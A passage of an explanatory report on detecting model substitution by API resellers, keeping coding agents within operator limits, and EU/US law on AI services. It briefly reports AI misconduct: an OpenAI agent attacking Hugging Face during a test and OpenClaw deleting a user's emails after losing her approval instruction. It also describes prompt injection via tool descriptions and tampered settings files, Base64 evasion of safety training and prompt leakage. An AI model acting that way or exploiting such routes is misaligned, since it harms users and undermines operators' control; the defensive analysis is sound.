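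Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found similar variation among ten commercial gateways. Their classifier recognised 97% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. The share was about as high at two gateways but 13% at another. They couldn't see inside the gateways, so they report possible substitution without claiming to know the cause.

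### Fingerprints that need no weights

A reliable test has to work whatever system prompt and settings the reseller uses. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. The model answers these questions, which are often about a number, the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models answer differently. Common facts are less useful because most models know them, and very obscure facts are less useful because a model's guesses about them change from one attempt to the next.

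The tester asks the official model to propose such facts, keeps those it recalls consistently, and repeats the questions to measure how often it contradicts itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers kept 681 questions, and the official model's answers differed from its recorded ones on 4.3% of them. The tester then puts the same questions to the reseller and raises an alarm if the reseller's answers differ from the recorded ones significantly more often than the official model's do.

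In tests on 16 models, this method caught all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. It also raised none in 30 more honest trials with varied system prompts and temperatures, 29 of which model equality testing wrongly flagged. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 real endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which were selling Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. For Opus 4.6, the mismatch rate ranged from 4.3% on one platform to 47.9% on another. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation.

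Partial swaps are harder to detect this way. With two rounds of questions, the test reached a 95% detection rate only when the service sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class. A reseller who swapped one request in ten would be more likely to escape detection.

A model can be identified by the choices it makes when asked to answer at random. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for answers such as a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Comparing how often each answer appeared gave an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with 240 one-token answers had an equal error rate of 9.5% and cost at most a few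 cents. The study had to leave out models whose reasoning can't be switched off, including some flagship models.

IRIS, a test introduced in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), also estimates the share of swapped answers, using random numbers and strings. Suppose 2% of the official model's answers and 82% of a known substitute's look untypical of the official model. If 10% of a reseller's answers look untypical, the estimated share is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02), or 10%. In simulations where 30% of answers were swapped, 80 requests were enough to detect the swap in 85% of the cases IRIS could handle. It set aside 54 of 272 pairs of models, some because the models were closely related. The paper also cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a reseller willing to pay for such training could defeat some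 of these tests.

### Changes by the model's maker

Tests that use the official service as the reference can catch a reseller that substitutes a different model, but not a maker that quietly changes its own. If Anthropic altered Claude, both sides of the comparison might change together. To detect that, a tester has to compare the official service's current answers with its past ones.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using prompts they call border inputs. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token each time. But for a border input, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The tester finds a few such prompts, records the answers and repeats the prompts later. If one of the two tokens disappears,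 something has probably changed.

Over 23 days, the researchers monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different, larger model. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method can't show whether a change made the answers worse, or whether it came from new weights or new server software. But it could have provided dated evidence in disputes such as the one over Opus 4.8, where users had only their impressions.

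### Who could run the tests

An ordinary user can afford these tests but would find them hard to run. Suppose the developer suspects that her code editor isn't using the model she picked for the payment test. If she types the test questions into the editor's chat window, the harness adds its own material to the prompt, which may change the answers. She would need direct access to the service behind the editor, a trusted reference to compare against, and some knowledge of statistics.

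Her employer is better placed to test this if it runs its own gateway. It can mix test prompts into its staff's normal requests to a reseller, send the same prompts to the model's maker, and compare the answers. Mixing them in matters because a dishonest service that recognises a test can answer it with the real model. For the same reason, an outside tester should buy access as an ordinary customer and keep changing the questions.

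University researchers or consumer organisations could test services that many people use and publish the results. Some websites already offer automatic checks for substitution. Several resellers display badges claiming to have passed model verification, but a badge on the seller's own pricing page is weak evidence unless an independent tester confirms it. In their reseller study, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining an identity check, a comparison of answers, repeated benchmark runs and a check of who legally owns the service. They advise researchers to repeat a small identity check daily or every few thousand requests, because a service can change models after passing.

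At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a site that tested an honest service every day would wrongly flag it about 18 times a year, so the site should repeat the test with new prompts and ask the service about its settings before publishing an accusation. The developer's employer doesn't have to prove a swap before moving its work elsewhere. It can leave if a reseller's answers keep differing from the official model's and the reseller can't explain why.

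## Keeping an agent to its operator's instructions

An agent can break its employer's rules even when the employer knows which model is answering. Suppose the online shop's technical lead writes the standing instructions for the assistant that all the shop's developers use. The shop is the operator, and the developer with the failing payment test is the user. One instruction is "never touch live payment data", meaning the real charges, refunds and card details of the shop's customers. The agent may use the payment company's test server freely.

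Operator intent means the goals and limits that an agent should keep to throughout a long task, regardless of what it reads or which model is running. It covers more than the exact wording of the operator's instructions. "Touch" could mean only changing data, but the technical lead presumably doesn't want the agent to read customers' card details or copy last month's refunds into a test file either.

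### The order of authority

A model reads its whole prompt as one run of text, in which an operator's rule and a sentence in a downloaded file can look alike. Labels mark where each message came from, and training teaches the model which labels to obey first. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on conflicts between instructions of different rank, so that it learned to follow the higher-ranked instruction and ignore the lower-ranked one.

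OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels and adds a category with no authority. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", so in the payment example the shop is at the developer level and the woman fixing the test is at the user level.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | What outranks them |
|---|---|---|
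| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in its own messages to the model | Root |
| Developer | The operator, with some defaults from OpenAI | Root and system |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Everything above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | Everything above |

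Suppose the prompt contains the shop's limit, the user's request to fix the test, and her later message "check it against yesterday's real refunds". The agent has also opened a code file with a comment that recommends running the tests on the live server. The model should first collect the possible instructions from the system, developer and user messages. This excludes the comment, which arrived as a tool result. The model should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. The request to use real refunds conflicts with the shop's limit, so the agent should use test data instead and tell her that it can't use the real refunds.

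An instruction can also conflict with the purpose of a higher-ranking one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a car dealer's sales bot is allowed to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue, and a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The bot should refuse, although no rule mentions a minimum price. Lower-ranking text should not change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether the text gives an order, a moral reason or a clever argument.

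When two instructions have the same level of authority, the later one normally takes precedence. If the user had set the limit on live data herself, she could lift it. The current Spec, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, gives the example of a user who has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. When she asks for a chocolate cake, the model should remind her of the rule, then place the order if she confirms. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should not question an order of cupcakes for her child's class, because her rule was not meant to cover that.

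In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi proposes letting users set firmer limits on themselves that take real effort to undo. A user can already get something close to this if the app lets her write the standing instructions, because a limit she sets there as operator outranks her later chat messages.

### How well models comply

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and repeated this when it published the October 2026 version. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. So an operator can't treat either document as a description of what a model will do.

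The study of leaking system prompts by Yang and colleagues gives a rough measure of how often models fail to follow an operator's instruction. Even assuming that every app that kept its prompt private had an instruction to do so, about 80% of the apps with such an instruction leaked. Secrecy is a hard case, because the model has to work from a text while hiding it, and newer models may do better. Still, the operators had put the rule in the system prompt, where it carries the most weight, and ordinary questions were enough to get past it.

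*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety training can also fail on inputs unlike those it used. Most of that training uses plain text in a few common languages, but the model can also read rarer languages and encodings such as Base64, which turns data into a string of letters and digits. An attacker can write a forbidden request in a form the model understands but its safety training never covered.

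A model can also break limits without an attacker's involvement, because the limits block its goal. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links OpenAI's October update to its model guidelines to the scrutiny that followed the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face during a test.

### What operators may change at OpenAI and Anthropic

The October 2026 Spec groups OpenAI's rules under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within what remains. thezvi describes this ranking as essentially unchanged.

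Anthropic uses a similar order for Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice or security work. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with Claude's constitution.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
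| The provider's fixed rules | Root rules, which no message can override | The constitution, which guidelines must not contradict |
| What operators may do | Restrict topics, set a role and change most defaults | Restrict or adjust Claude's help, without giving reasons for reasonable instructions |
| What users may do | Direct the work and change defaults the operator has left open | The same, with slightly less trust than operators get |
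| What operators can't remove | Root and system rules | Those fixed rules, and a set of basic protections for users |

Under the January 2026 constitution, an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, point them to emergency help when a life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

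OpenAI's root rules apply to every app and include bans on using its models for manipulation or mass surveillance. But some of its promises to users cover only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In those products, people should have easy access to reliable safety information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages operators who build on its models to do the same but does not require it, and points out that people can always use ChatGPT instead. That option helps a person talking to a shop's chatbot only if she knows she is missing something.

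*Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI combines a few hard rules with a larger set of changeable defaults to give users and operators as much freedom as safety allows. For example, a user may ask the model to insult her for fun, because her request outranks the policy against abuse. thezvi contrasts this reliance on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for an operator to predict what happens when two instructions conflict. Character matters more in situations that instructions don't address, where OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also argues that models now need more judgement to act well.

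In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a professor of law, credits Anthropic with openly admitting that its interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. But he finds the constitution's section on further guidelines too short and abstract, and he can't tell where the guidelines come from or how they rank against each other. An operator whose instructions conflict with an unpublished guideline would see only that Claude didn't follow them.

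OpenAI's update also lowered one safeguard that matters to the shop. In the 2025 version, the duty to control side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, was a root rule. The new version makes it a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on what counts as authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and operators can therefore override it explicitly. thezvi regrets the change but notes the view that it matters little because users could already authorise such actions. The shop should write down its limit rather than rely on the model's default caution, which a developer in a hurry can switch off with one sentence.

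### How a limit gets lost

The shop's limit takes up fewer than ten tokens. By the end of the simulated bug fix, the context would also contain nearly 20,000 others, most of them about code. A job that runs for hours can exceed the context window, so the harness has to cut or summarise the history. In ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain in the model's context.

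A summary of the payment fix might read: "The refund is one cent short. The rounding function has been changed. Two tests still fail." It leaves out the limit on live data, probably because the limit hasn't come up yet. Summaries tend to record what an agent did, so they can omit instructions about what not to do. OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval in this way before it deleted her emails.

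Dropping old material doesn't always harm an agent. When Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced old tool results with placeholders, their agent solved as many programming problems as before. But they removed only tool results. Instructions need different treatment because the agent can't recover them once the harness drops them, whereas it can reread a file.

A summary that mentions the limit can still weaken it. Under OpenAI's ranking, the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so a limit that survives only in a summary labelled as the model's own text loses its authority. The harness could label the summary as a user message instead, but this gives everything in it the user's authority. If the summary repeated a web page's advice to test refunds on the live server, that advice would appear to come from the user. The harness can avoid both problems by leaving instructions out of the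 summary and adding the original instructions back afterwards.

#### Instructions from files, tools and memory

The web page in that example could contain a prompt injection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and lists several related attacks. The order of authority protects against some of these attacks better than others.

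Instructions in a web page have no authority, so a well-trained model should ignore them. Tool descriptions are harder to guard against because the model receives them in a system or developer message. If an attacker has written instructions into the description of an add-on tool, those instructions can reach the model with the same authority as the operator's. Notes saved from earlier sessions raise the same problem if the harness loads them as trusted text.

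An attacker can also plant false data instead of an instruction. Suppose someone changes a settings file so that the entry named "test server" contains the live server's address. When the agent runs the payment test, it issues real refunds. Ranking instructions doesn't prevent this, because the agent is following the correct instruction.

#### Helpers and new models

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. A sub-agent that receives only the task "find out why the refund is one cent short" doesn't know what limits the operator set. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials, which creates more ways for their authority to drift from what the human delegated. OpenAI requires an agent to hold its sub-agents to the limits it works under and to pass on any later change, including an order to stop. The 2026 version of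 its rules adds that a model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

A limit that an operator sets in its prompt can stop working when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same, because operators tune their wording to one model. Even weeks of testing can miss the effect of a single instruction, as Anthropic found when it limited the length of Claude Code's answers.

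Moving to another provider can also change an instruction's rank, because one harness may send it at the user level and another in the system prompt.

Defaults also change between models. Each OpenAI model should follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. In October 2026 OpenAI removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. An operator that had never specified a style, because the old default suited it, may get different answers from a model trained on the new version. Before switching models, an operator should therefore check the behaviors it has left to the defaults as well as those it has specified.

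### Keeping the limit through a long task

The simplest remedy is to send the limit with every request. The harness rebuilds the prompt each time anyway, so it can copy the operator's instructions from their original file instead of from the conversation, where a summary could remove them. In the simulated bug fix, sending the 1,800-token instruction file with nine requests uses 16,200 tokens in total. Operators should keep the file short to save tokens and because a rule is easier to overlook among a hundred others.

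In Codex, a rule in the project's instruction file has the same rank as the user's own messages, so she can override it with a later message. To set a limit that she can't lift, the shop has to put it in a developer message or, better, in software that she doesn't control.

#### A record outside the conversation

For longer jobs, the harness can keep a record of what the agent may do. OpenAI suggests a partly structured format with named fields, which software can check. For the payment fix it might look like this:

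| Field | Entry for the payment fix |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Read files, edit files, run tests |
| `tool_constraints` | Payment requests go only to the test server |
| `latest_time` | 18:00 today |
| `max_cost` | $5 |
| `additional_details` | Never read, copy or change live payment data |

The harness checks the record after each summary, gives a copy to every helper and passes it to any model that takes over. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. Every record needs an expiry time, when the agent stops until someone renews its permission, so that a forgotten agent doesn't keep working indefinitely. OpenAI also warns against making the record so narrow that the agent has to ask about every trivial step.

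The agent should keep to the recorded limits even when breaking them would help the user. In the Spec's example of a business trip to London, the user agrees to a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and the agent must ask again before exceeding either. Loose wording doesn't widen the limits. In another example that Clubic describes, a user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent must not invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

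#### Checking each tool call with ordinary code

Re-sent instructions and records still depend on the model to obey them. Ordinary software can enforce part of the limit whether the model obeys or not. For the payment test, the check that Surapani and colleagues recommend at each tool call could work as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call, for example a command that sends a refund to a particular address.
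2. Before anything runs, the checking program reads the operation, the address and the arguments.
3. It looks up who delegated the task, what the record allows, and whether the permission has expired.
4. It looks at where the idea for the action came from, if the harness keeps track of that. A refund that the user asked for deserves more trust than one that a web page suggested.
5. If the address isn't the test server's, the program refuses, records the attempt and tells the model why.
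6. The model tries another way or reports to the user that it can't continue.

A refusal doesn't depend on how persuasive the hidden instruction was, what language it used, whether the model remembers the limit, or which model is running.

A check on an agent's actions has to run in the right place. For example, an agent might run a command that starts the shop's tests. A program that reads only the command would detect nothing wrong, but the tests may take the server's address from the settings file that the attacker changed. A program that monitors network connections would detect the live address and block it. Surapani and colleagues traced one refused action through a complete system and found that the outcome depended on where the check ran.

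They also describe an unsolved problem they call aggregation bounds, meaning limits on what many permitted steps add up to. The files the agent reads may each be harmless but together reveal what a customer bought and when. A program that checks one call at a time won't detect this.

Some limits are also hard to write as code. A program can easily compare addresses, but it can't reliably tell whether a line in an old support message is live payment data. The shop can enforce the limit on addresses with software, give the agent only a test key so that the payment company also refuses live requests, and leave the rest to the model.

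### Progent and Conseca

The technical lead can write the checking program's rules for a permanent limit once. Other rules have to fit the task, because an agent that fixes a refund test needs different permissions from one that updates the shop's photos. The research systems Progent and Conseca regulate agents through policies, which are sets of rules on what the agent may do. According to Villa and colleagues, the main difference is that Progent lets user prompts trigger changes to the policy, while Conseca divides the work between two agents in a more fixed structure.

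Under Progent's approach, the developer could begin with permission to edit the refund code. If she later asked the agent to update the documentation too, the policy could expand to allow it, without her having to start again or ask the technical lead. The policy might expand too far if she asks for too much or if the system mistakes an attacker's text for her request. The shop could reduce that risk by letting user prompts change the policy only within the operator's limits. Surapani and colleagues recommend the same for delegation in general, with each party allowed to pass on only part of the authority it received.

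One agent can do the work while a second sets the rules. The agent that repairs the refund code has to read files, test results and perhaps web pages, any of which may contain hidden instructions. If the second agent never reads that material, those instructions can't cause it to widen the policy. Kim and colleagues see a similar advantage in giving planning and execution to separate models. But an agent that sees less of the work may also forbid steps the job needs. If it reads the same files to avoid this, it becomes open to the same attacks.

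Villa and colleagues argue that such proposals are hard to compare because they lack a shared formal basis. They suggest two requirements: the system should do what people expect when nobody attacks it, which they call completeness, and it should keep doing so under attack. A policy that blocked every request to the payment company would meet the second requirement for live data but fail the first, because the agent could never run the refund test. For the shop, Conseca's separation suits unattended work, where nobody can correct a policy that has become too permissive. Progent's flexibility suits a developer who is watching the agent and changes her mind as she goes.

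### Replaying old tasks before changing models

When the shop wants a new model, or the provider retires the old one, it can run a fixed set of earlier jobs through the new model before anyone relies on it. The payment fix could be one of them:

1. The shop saves a copy of the code as it was before the fix, with the instructions, the tools and the harness version.
2. It replaces the live payment server with a decoy that records every request and does nothing else.
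3. It adds versions of the job designed to lose the limit. One runs long enough to force a summary, one hides an instruction in a code comment, and one has a settings file with the wrong address.
4. It runs each version many times with the old model and the new one.
5. It accepts the new model only if the refund test passes about as often as before and the decoy has recorded no requests.

Villa and colleagues write such a double requirement as φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂, where φ₁ stands for being helpful, φ₂ for doing no harm, and ∧ for "and". A run that repairs the rounding but contacts the decoy therefore fails, however good the repair, whereas averaging the two scores would hide the failure.

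Repetition matters because breaches may be rare. If the new model breaks the limit in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs show no breach at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent breaks a limit in 5% of runs, 20 clean runs would still happen by luck 36% of the time, and 60 would happen about 5% of the time. Detecting a breach rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 runs. A shop can do that for one important limit, but hardly for every line in its instructions, so it still needs the code check to catch the model's breaches.

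A replay is also unreliable if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real, even in what appears to be a simulation or evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. A decoy that looks like the real server makes the test depend less on the model following that rule.

The shop should replay the tasks with every model that might answer, including fallbacks. If a job can start on Fable 5 and switch to Opus halfway, the test should include that switch, because Opus continues a conversation it didn't write. The shop should also add tasks over time, such as jobs in which an agent broke a limit in real use, so that the next model is tested on them.

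### When the operator's intent works against the user

So far the shop's limit has protected its customers, and the developer has no reason to resent it. But an operator can also write instructions that benefit itself at the user's expense, and the user usually can't read them.

In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a store tells its assistant to steer customers towards its own products when they ask about competitors', and the model should comply. The Spec forbids the model to promote paid plans for OpenAI or other model providers against the user's interest, but that rule doesn't cover a shop's own goods. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That expectation is reasonable for a recipe app, which people can easily leave, but less so when users don't know that a restriction exists, and even less so when an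 employer chooses the tool.

A restriction can also be in the user's interest even when it blocks what she wants at that moment. OpenAI's maths tutor should give a pupil hints and withhold the full solution, even if the pupil tells it to ignore its instructions. The model often can't tell whether a restriction is of this kind, and it may not even know whether the operator and the user are different people.

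Anthropic's ban on turning Claude against users sets a clearer limit on which operator instructions the model should follow. An operator may restrict Claude to discussing refunds, but may not have it secretly collect a user's personal data in violation of her rights. Cases between these two are harder. For example, the technical lead might tell the agent to record how long each developer takes to fix a test. This doesn't affect the agent's work, but the developer would want to know about it, and an honest operator would have told her.

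Sometimes the people with the most to lose from an agent's actions are neither its operator nor its user. Suppose a refund is one cent short because the shop told its agent always to round refunds down. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the agent may object politely and explain the effect on customers, but it should not report the shop to anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI does not want its models to enforce law or morality. A model that reported people would sometimes be wrong, and attackers could use hidden instructions to trigger reports. But the rule leaves the matter with the developer, who learns of the rounding only if the agent mentions it.

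Most conflicts will be more ordinary. The developer may find that the error appears only with real refunds, so the shop's limit keeps the agent from finishing a job that both she and the shop want done. The agent should stop and tell her that it can't use live payment data. She can then ask the technical lead, who may run the check personally or give the agent permission for a single refund.

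## What the law requires of each party

Companies set most of the rules described so far in their own contracts and settings, and can usually change them. Some laws apply regardless of the contract. Suppose the online shop is in the European Union, which has the most detailed rules. US law also matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and many app vendors are American.

### Personal data and who answers for it

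The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It covers the customer's name and email address in the test output and a log of what the developer typed and when, but not the shop's refund function.

Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. An agent that corrects a rounding error needs the amounts but not a real customer's name. Article 25 applies the same limit to default settings. DeepSeek Harness uploaded session logs by default, so DeepSeek would have to show that a stated purpose needed all the personal data in them, even if users could turn the uploads off.

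The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how to use personal data. It must have a legal ground for doing so, inform the people concerned and use only the data its purpose requires. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, under a contract, and needs the controller's permission to bring in another company (a sub-processor).

The facts determine who has which role. A German state's answers to common questions, which Fox Rothschild's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines* summarises, explain that companies can't assign responsibility as they please through contract wording. One company can also be controller for some data and processor for other data. For the payment fix, the roles would normally be these:

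| Party | Vendor-managed access | BYOK through the vendor's servers | BYOK with direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Controller for customers' data in the prompts | The same | The same |
| App vendor | Processor for the prompts, controller for its own analytics | The same | No role for the prompts, controller for its own analytics |
| Model provider | Sub-processor that the vendor brings in | Processor under the shop's own contract | Processor under the shop's own contract |

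Under vendor-managed access, the vendor is responsible to the shop if the provider mishandles the data. If the shop uses its own key, it has to check the provider's terms itself. If a contractor fixes the test through his personal subscription, the shop may have no processor contract with the provider. In all three arrangements, a provider that trains its own models on the prompts becomes a controller for that use because it chose the purpose.

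Under these rules, a vendor that starts sending the shop's prompts to another company's model adds a sub-processor, so it must tell the shop beforehand and let it object. A switch from Fable 5 to Opus on Anthropic's own servers adds no new company, so it triggers no such duty. People who use an assistant for purely private purposes are not controllers, so they have no right to object to a sub-processor and depend on the vendor's privacy notice for information.

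#### Where the guidance leaves doubt

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the roles in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Under the guidelines, only the controller may decide the "essential means": which data to use, whose data it is, how long to use it and who may see it. A processor may decide practical matters such as the choice of software.

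Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 is a hard case. Anthropic chose both the purpose, detecting abuse, and the period, which suggests that it is a controller for the stored copies. Anthropic could reply that the shop accepted the retention by choosing the model, and that detecting abuse is part of running a secure service. The EDPB guidelines, adopted in July 2021 before companies widely used such assistants, don't settle the question.

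While the guidelines were still a draft, DIGITALEUROPE, giving the technology industry's view, asked for a clearer line between essential and non-essential means in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines*. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the Board to clarify how much influence technology providers have when one party is much more powerful than the other. A small shop, for example, can't negotiate Anthropic's retention period, but as controller it is accountable for accepting it.

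#### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the change as a simplification. Companies that train or use AI can already claim a "legitimate interest" in processing personal data without consent, but they have to justify it case by case. The new text would create a presumption in their favour, according to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The activist Max Schrems called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Council added references to people's right to object and to companies' duty to take protective measures, but critics point out that both already apply.

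Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the changes as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Rudl (2026) judges in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

noyb expects user IDs and internet addresses to regularly fall outside the law, while Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names replaced by codes. The same data could then be personal for one company and its processors but not for an independent recipient that can't reasonably identify anyone. A model provider acting as the shop's processor would gain nothing from this, but the maker of a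 plugin that receives only a random device number might argue that the GDPR no longer applies to it. None of this is law, and talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position.

### Changing a service while people use it

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, protects consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. The developer isn't a consumer while she fixes the shop's test, but someone who subscribes to the same assistant for a hobby is. Member states may extend the rules to small businesses. The Directive also covers a free service if the company uses people's personal data for more than running the service or meeting legal requirements. A free chatbot that trains on personal data in its users' conversations would be covered.

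Under Article 19, a company may change a continuing service, beyond the updates that keep it working as promised, on these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The company informs the consumer clearly.
4. If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance what will change and when, and that she may leave. It has to use a form she can keep, such as an email.

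She then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counted from the notice or the change, whichever comes later. She loses this right if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost. A contract can't remove these protections.

Suppose a hobbyist pays €20 a month for an assistant that the vendor advertises as running on Claude Opus 5, and the vendor starts sending her requests to a cheaper model without telling her. The vendor breaks the third condition, even if its terms allow model changes and the cheaper model works just as well. If her results get noticeably worse, the vendor also breaks the fourth. The Directive's test for harm is objective and based on the quality and functions normal for such a service, so her dislike of the new model's tone might not count.

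She can also argue that the service no longer matches its description. The vendor then has to restore the promised model. If it doesn't, she can claim a proportionate price reduction or, unless the defect is minor, end the contract. If the swap lasted three months and a court found the service worth a quarter less, she would get back €15. The vendor is liable even if the model provider made the swap, and can try to recover the money from the provider under national law. If she used her own API key, she would have two contracts, and each company would be liable for its own part.

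The Directive makes her case easier to prove. When a defect appears during a continuing contract, the company has to show that the service was as promised, though she would presumably still have to point to some sign of a swap. Few people would go to court over €15, but consumer organisations may also bring cases.

Her position is weaker if the vendor promised only "an AI assistant". The vendor still had to inform her, but the Directive's remedies for a defective service apply only if what she got differs from what she could reasonably expect. Swapping one model for a similar one may not make enough difference.

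Several changes described earlier would come out differently for a consumer:

| Change | What the Directive settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 15 days' notice | Users had a right to know | Whether the loss was more than minor, and whether 15 days was reasonable |
| Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default effort and shows a message | Users who could restore the old level at no extra cost had no right to leave | Whether the contract gave a valid reason |
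| A bug makes Claude Code forget its reasoning | A fault that makes the service worse than promised needs a free repair within a reasonable time | How much worse the service had to be |
| Fable 5 launches with hidden limits | Article 19 doesn't apply, because nothing changed after the launch | Whether buyers could reasonably expect full-strength answers |

A false model name can also mislead consumers in breach of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing that law with a Digital Fairness Act. The rules on misleading actions and omissions would stay, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could itself enforce the new law against some infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide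 turnover. A new ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate would apply to every company that sells to consumers online. It might cover Vercel's consent question, which looked as if it came from Claude Code, if the user were a consumer.

The proposal is also meant to give clear rights to people who use an AI agent to shop, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and companies would then have 12 months to comply.

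### Deception and unfairness in US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

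Charging the GPT-5 price while secretly supplying a small open-weight model fits the definition of deception well. A privacy promise can also be deceptive. The FTC could argue that DeepSeek misled users by promising that a setting turned telemetry off "entirely", and DeepSeek could answer that its technical reference listed the session log as an exception.

Undisclosed routing is harder for the FTC to challenge if the vendor never promised a particular model, because the agency would have to show that the vendor's silence misled people. A provider that openly replaces a good model with a worse one doesn't deceive anyone, and Section 5 has no equivalent of Article 19's notice and 30-day right to leave.

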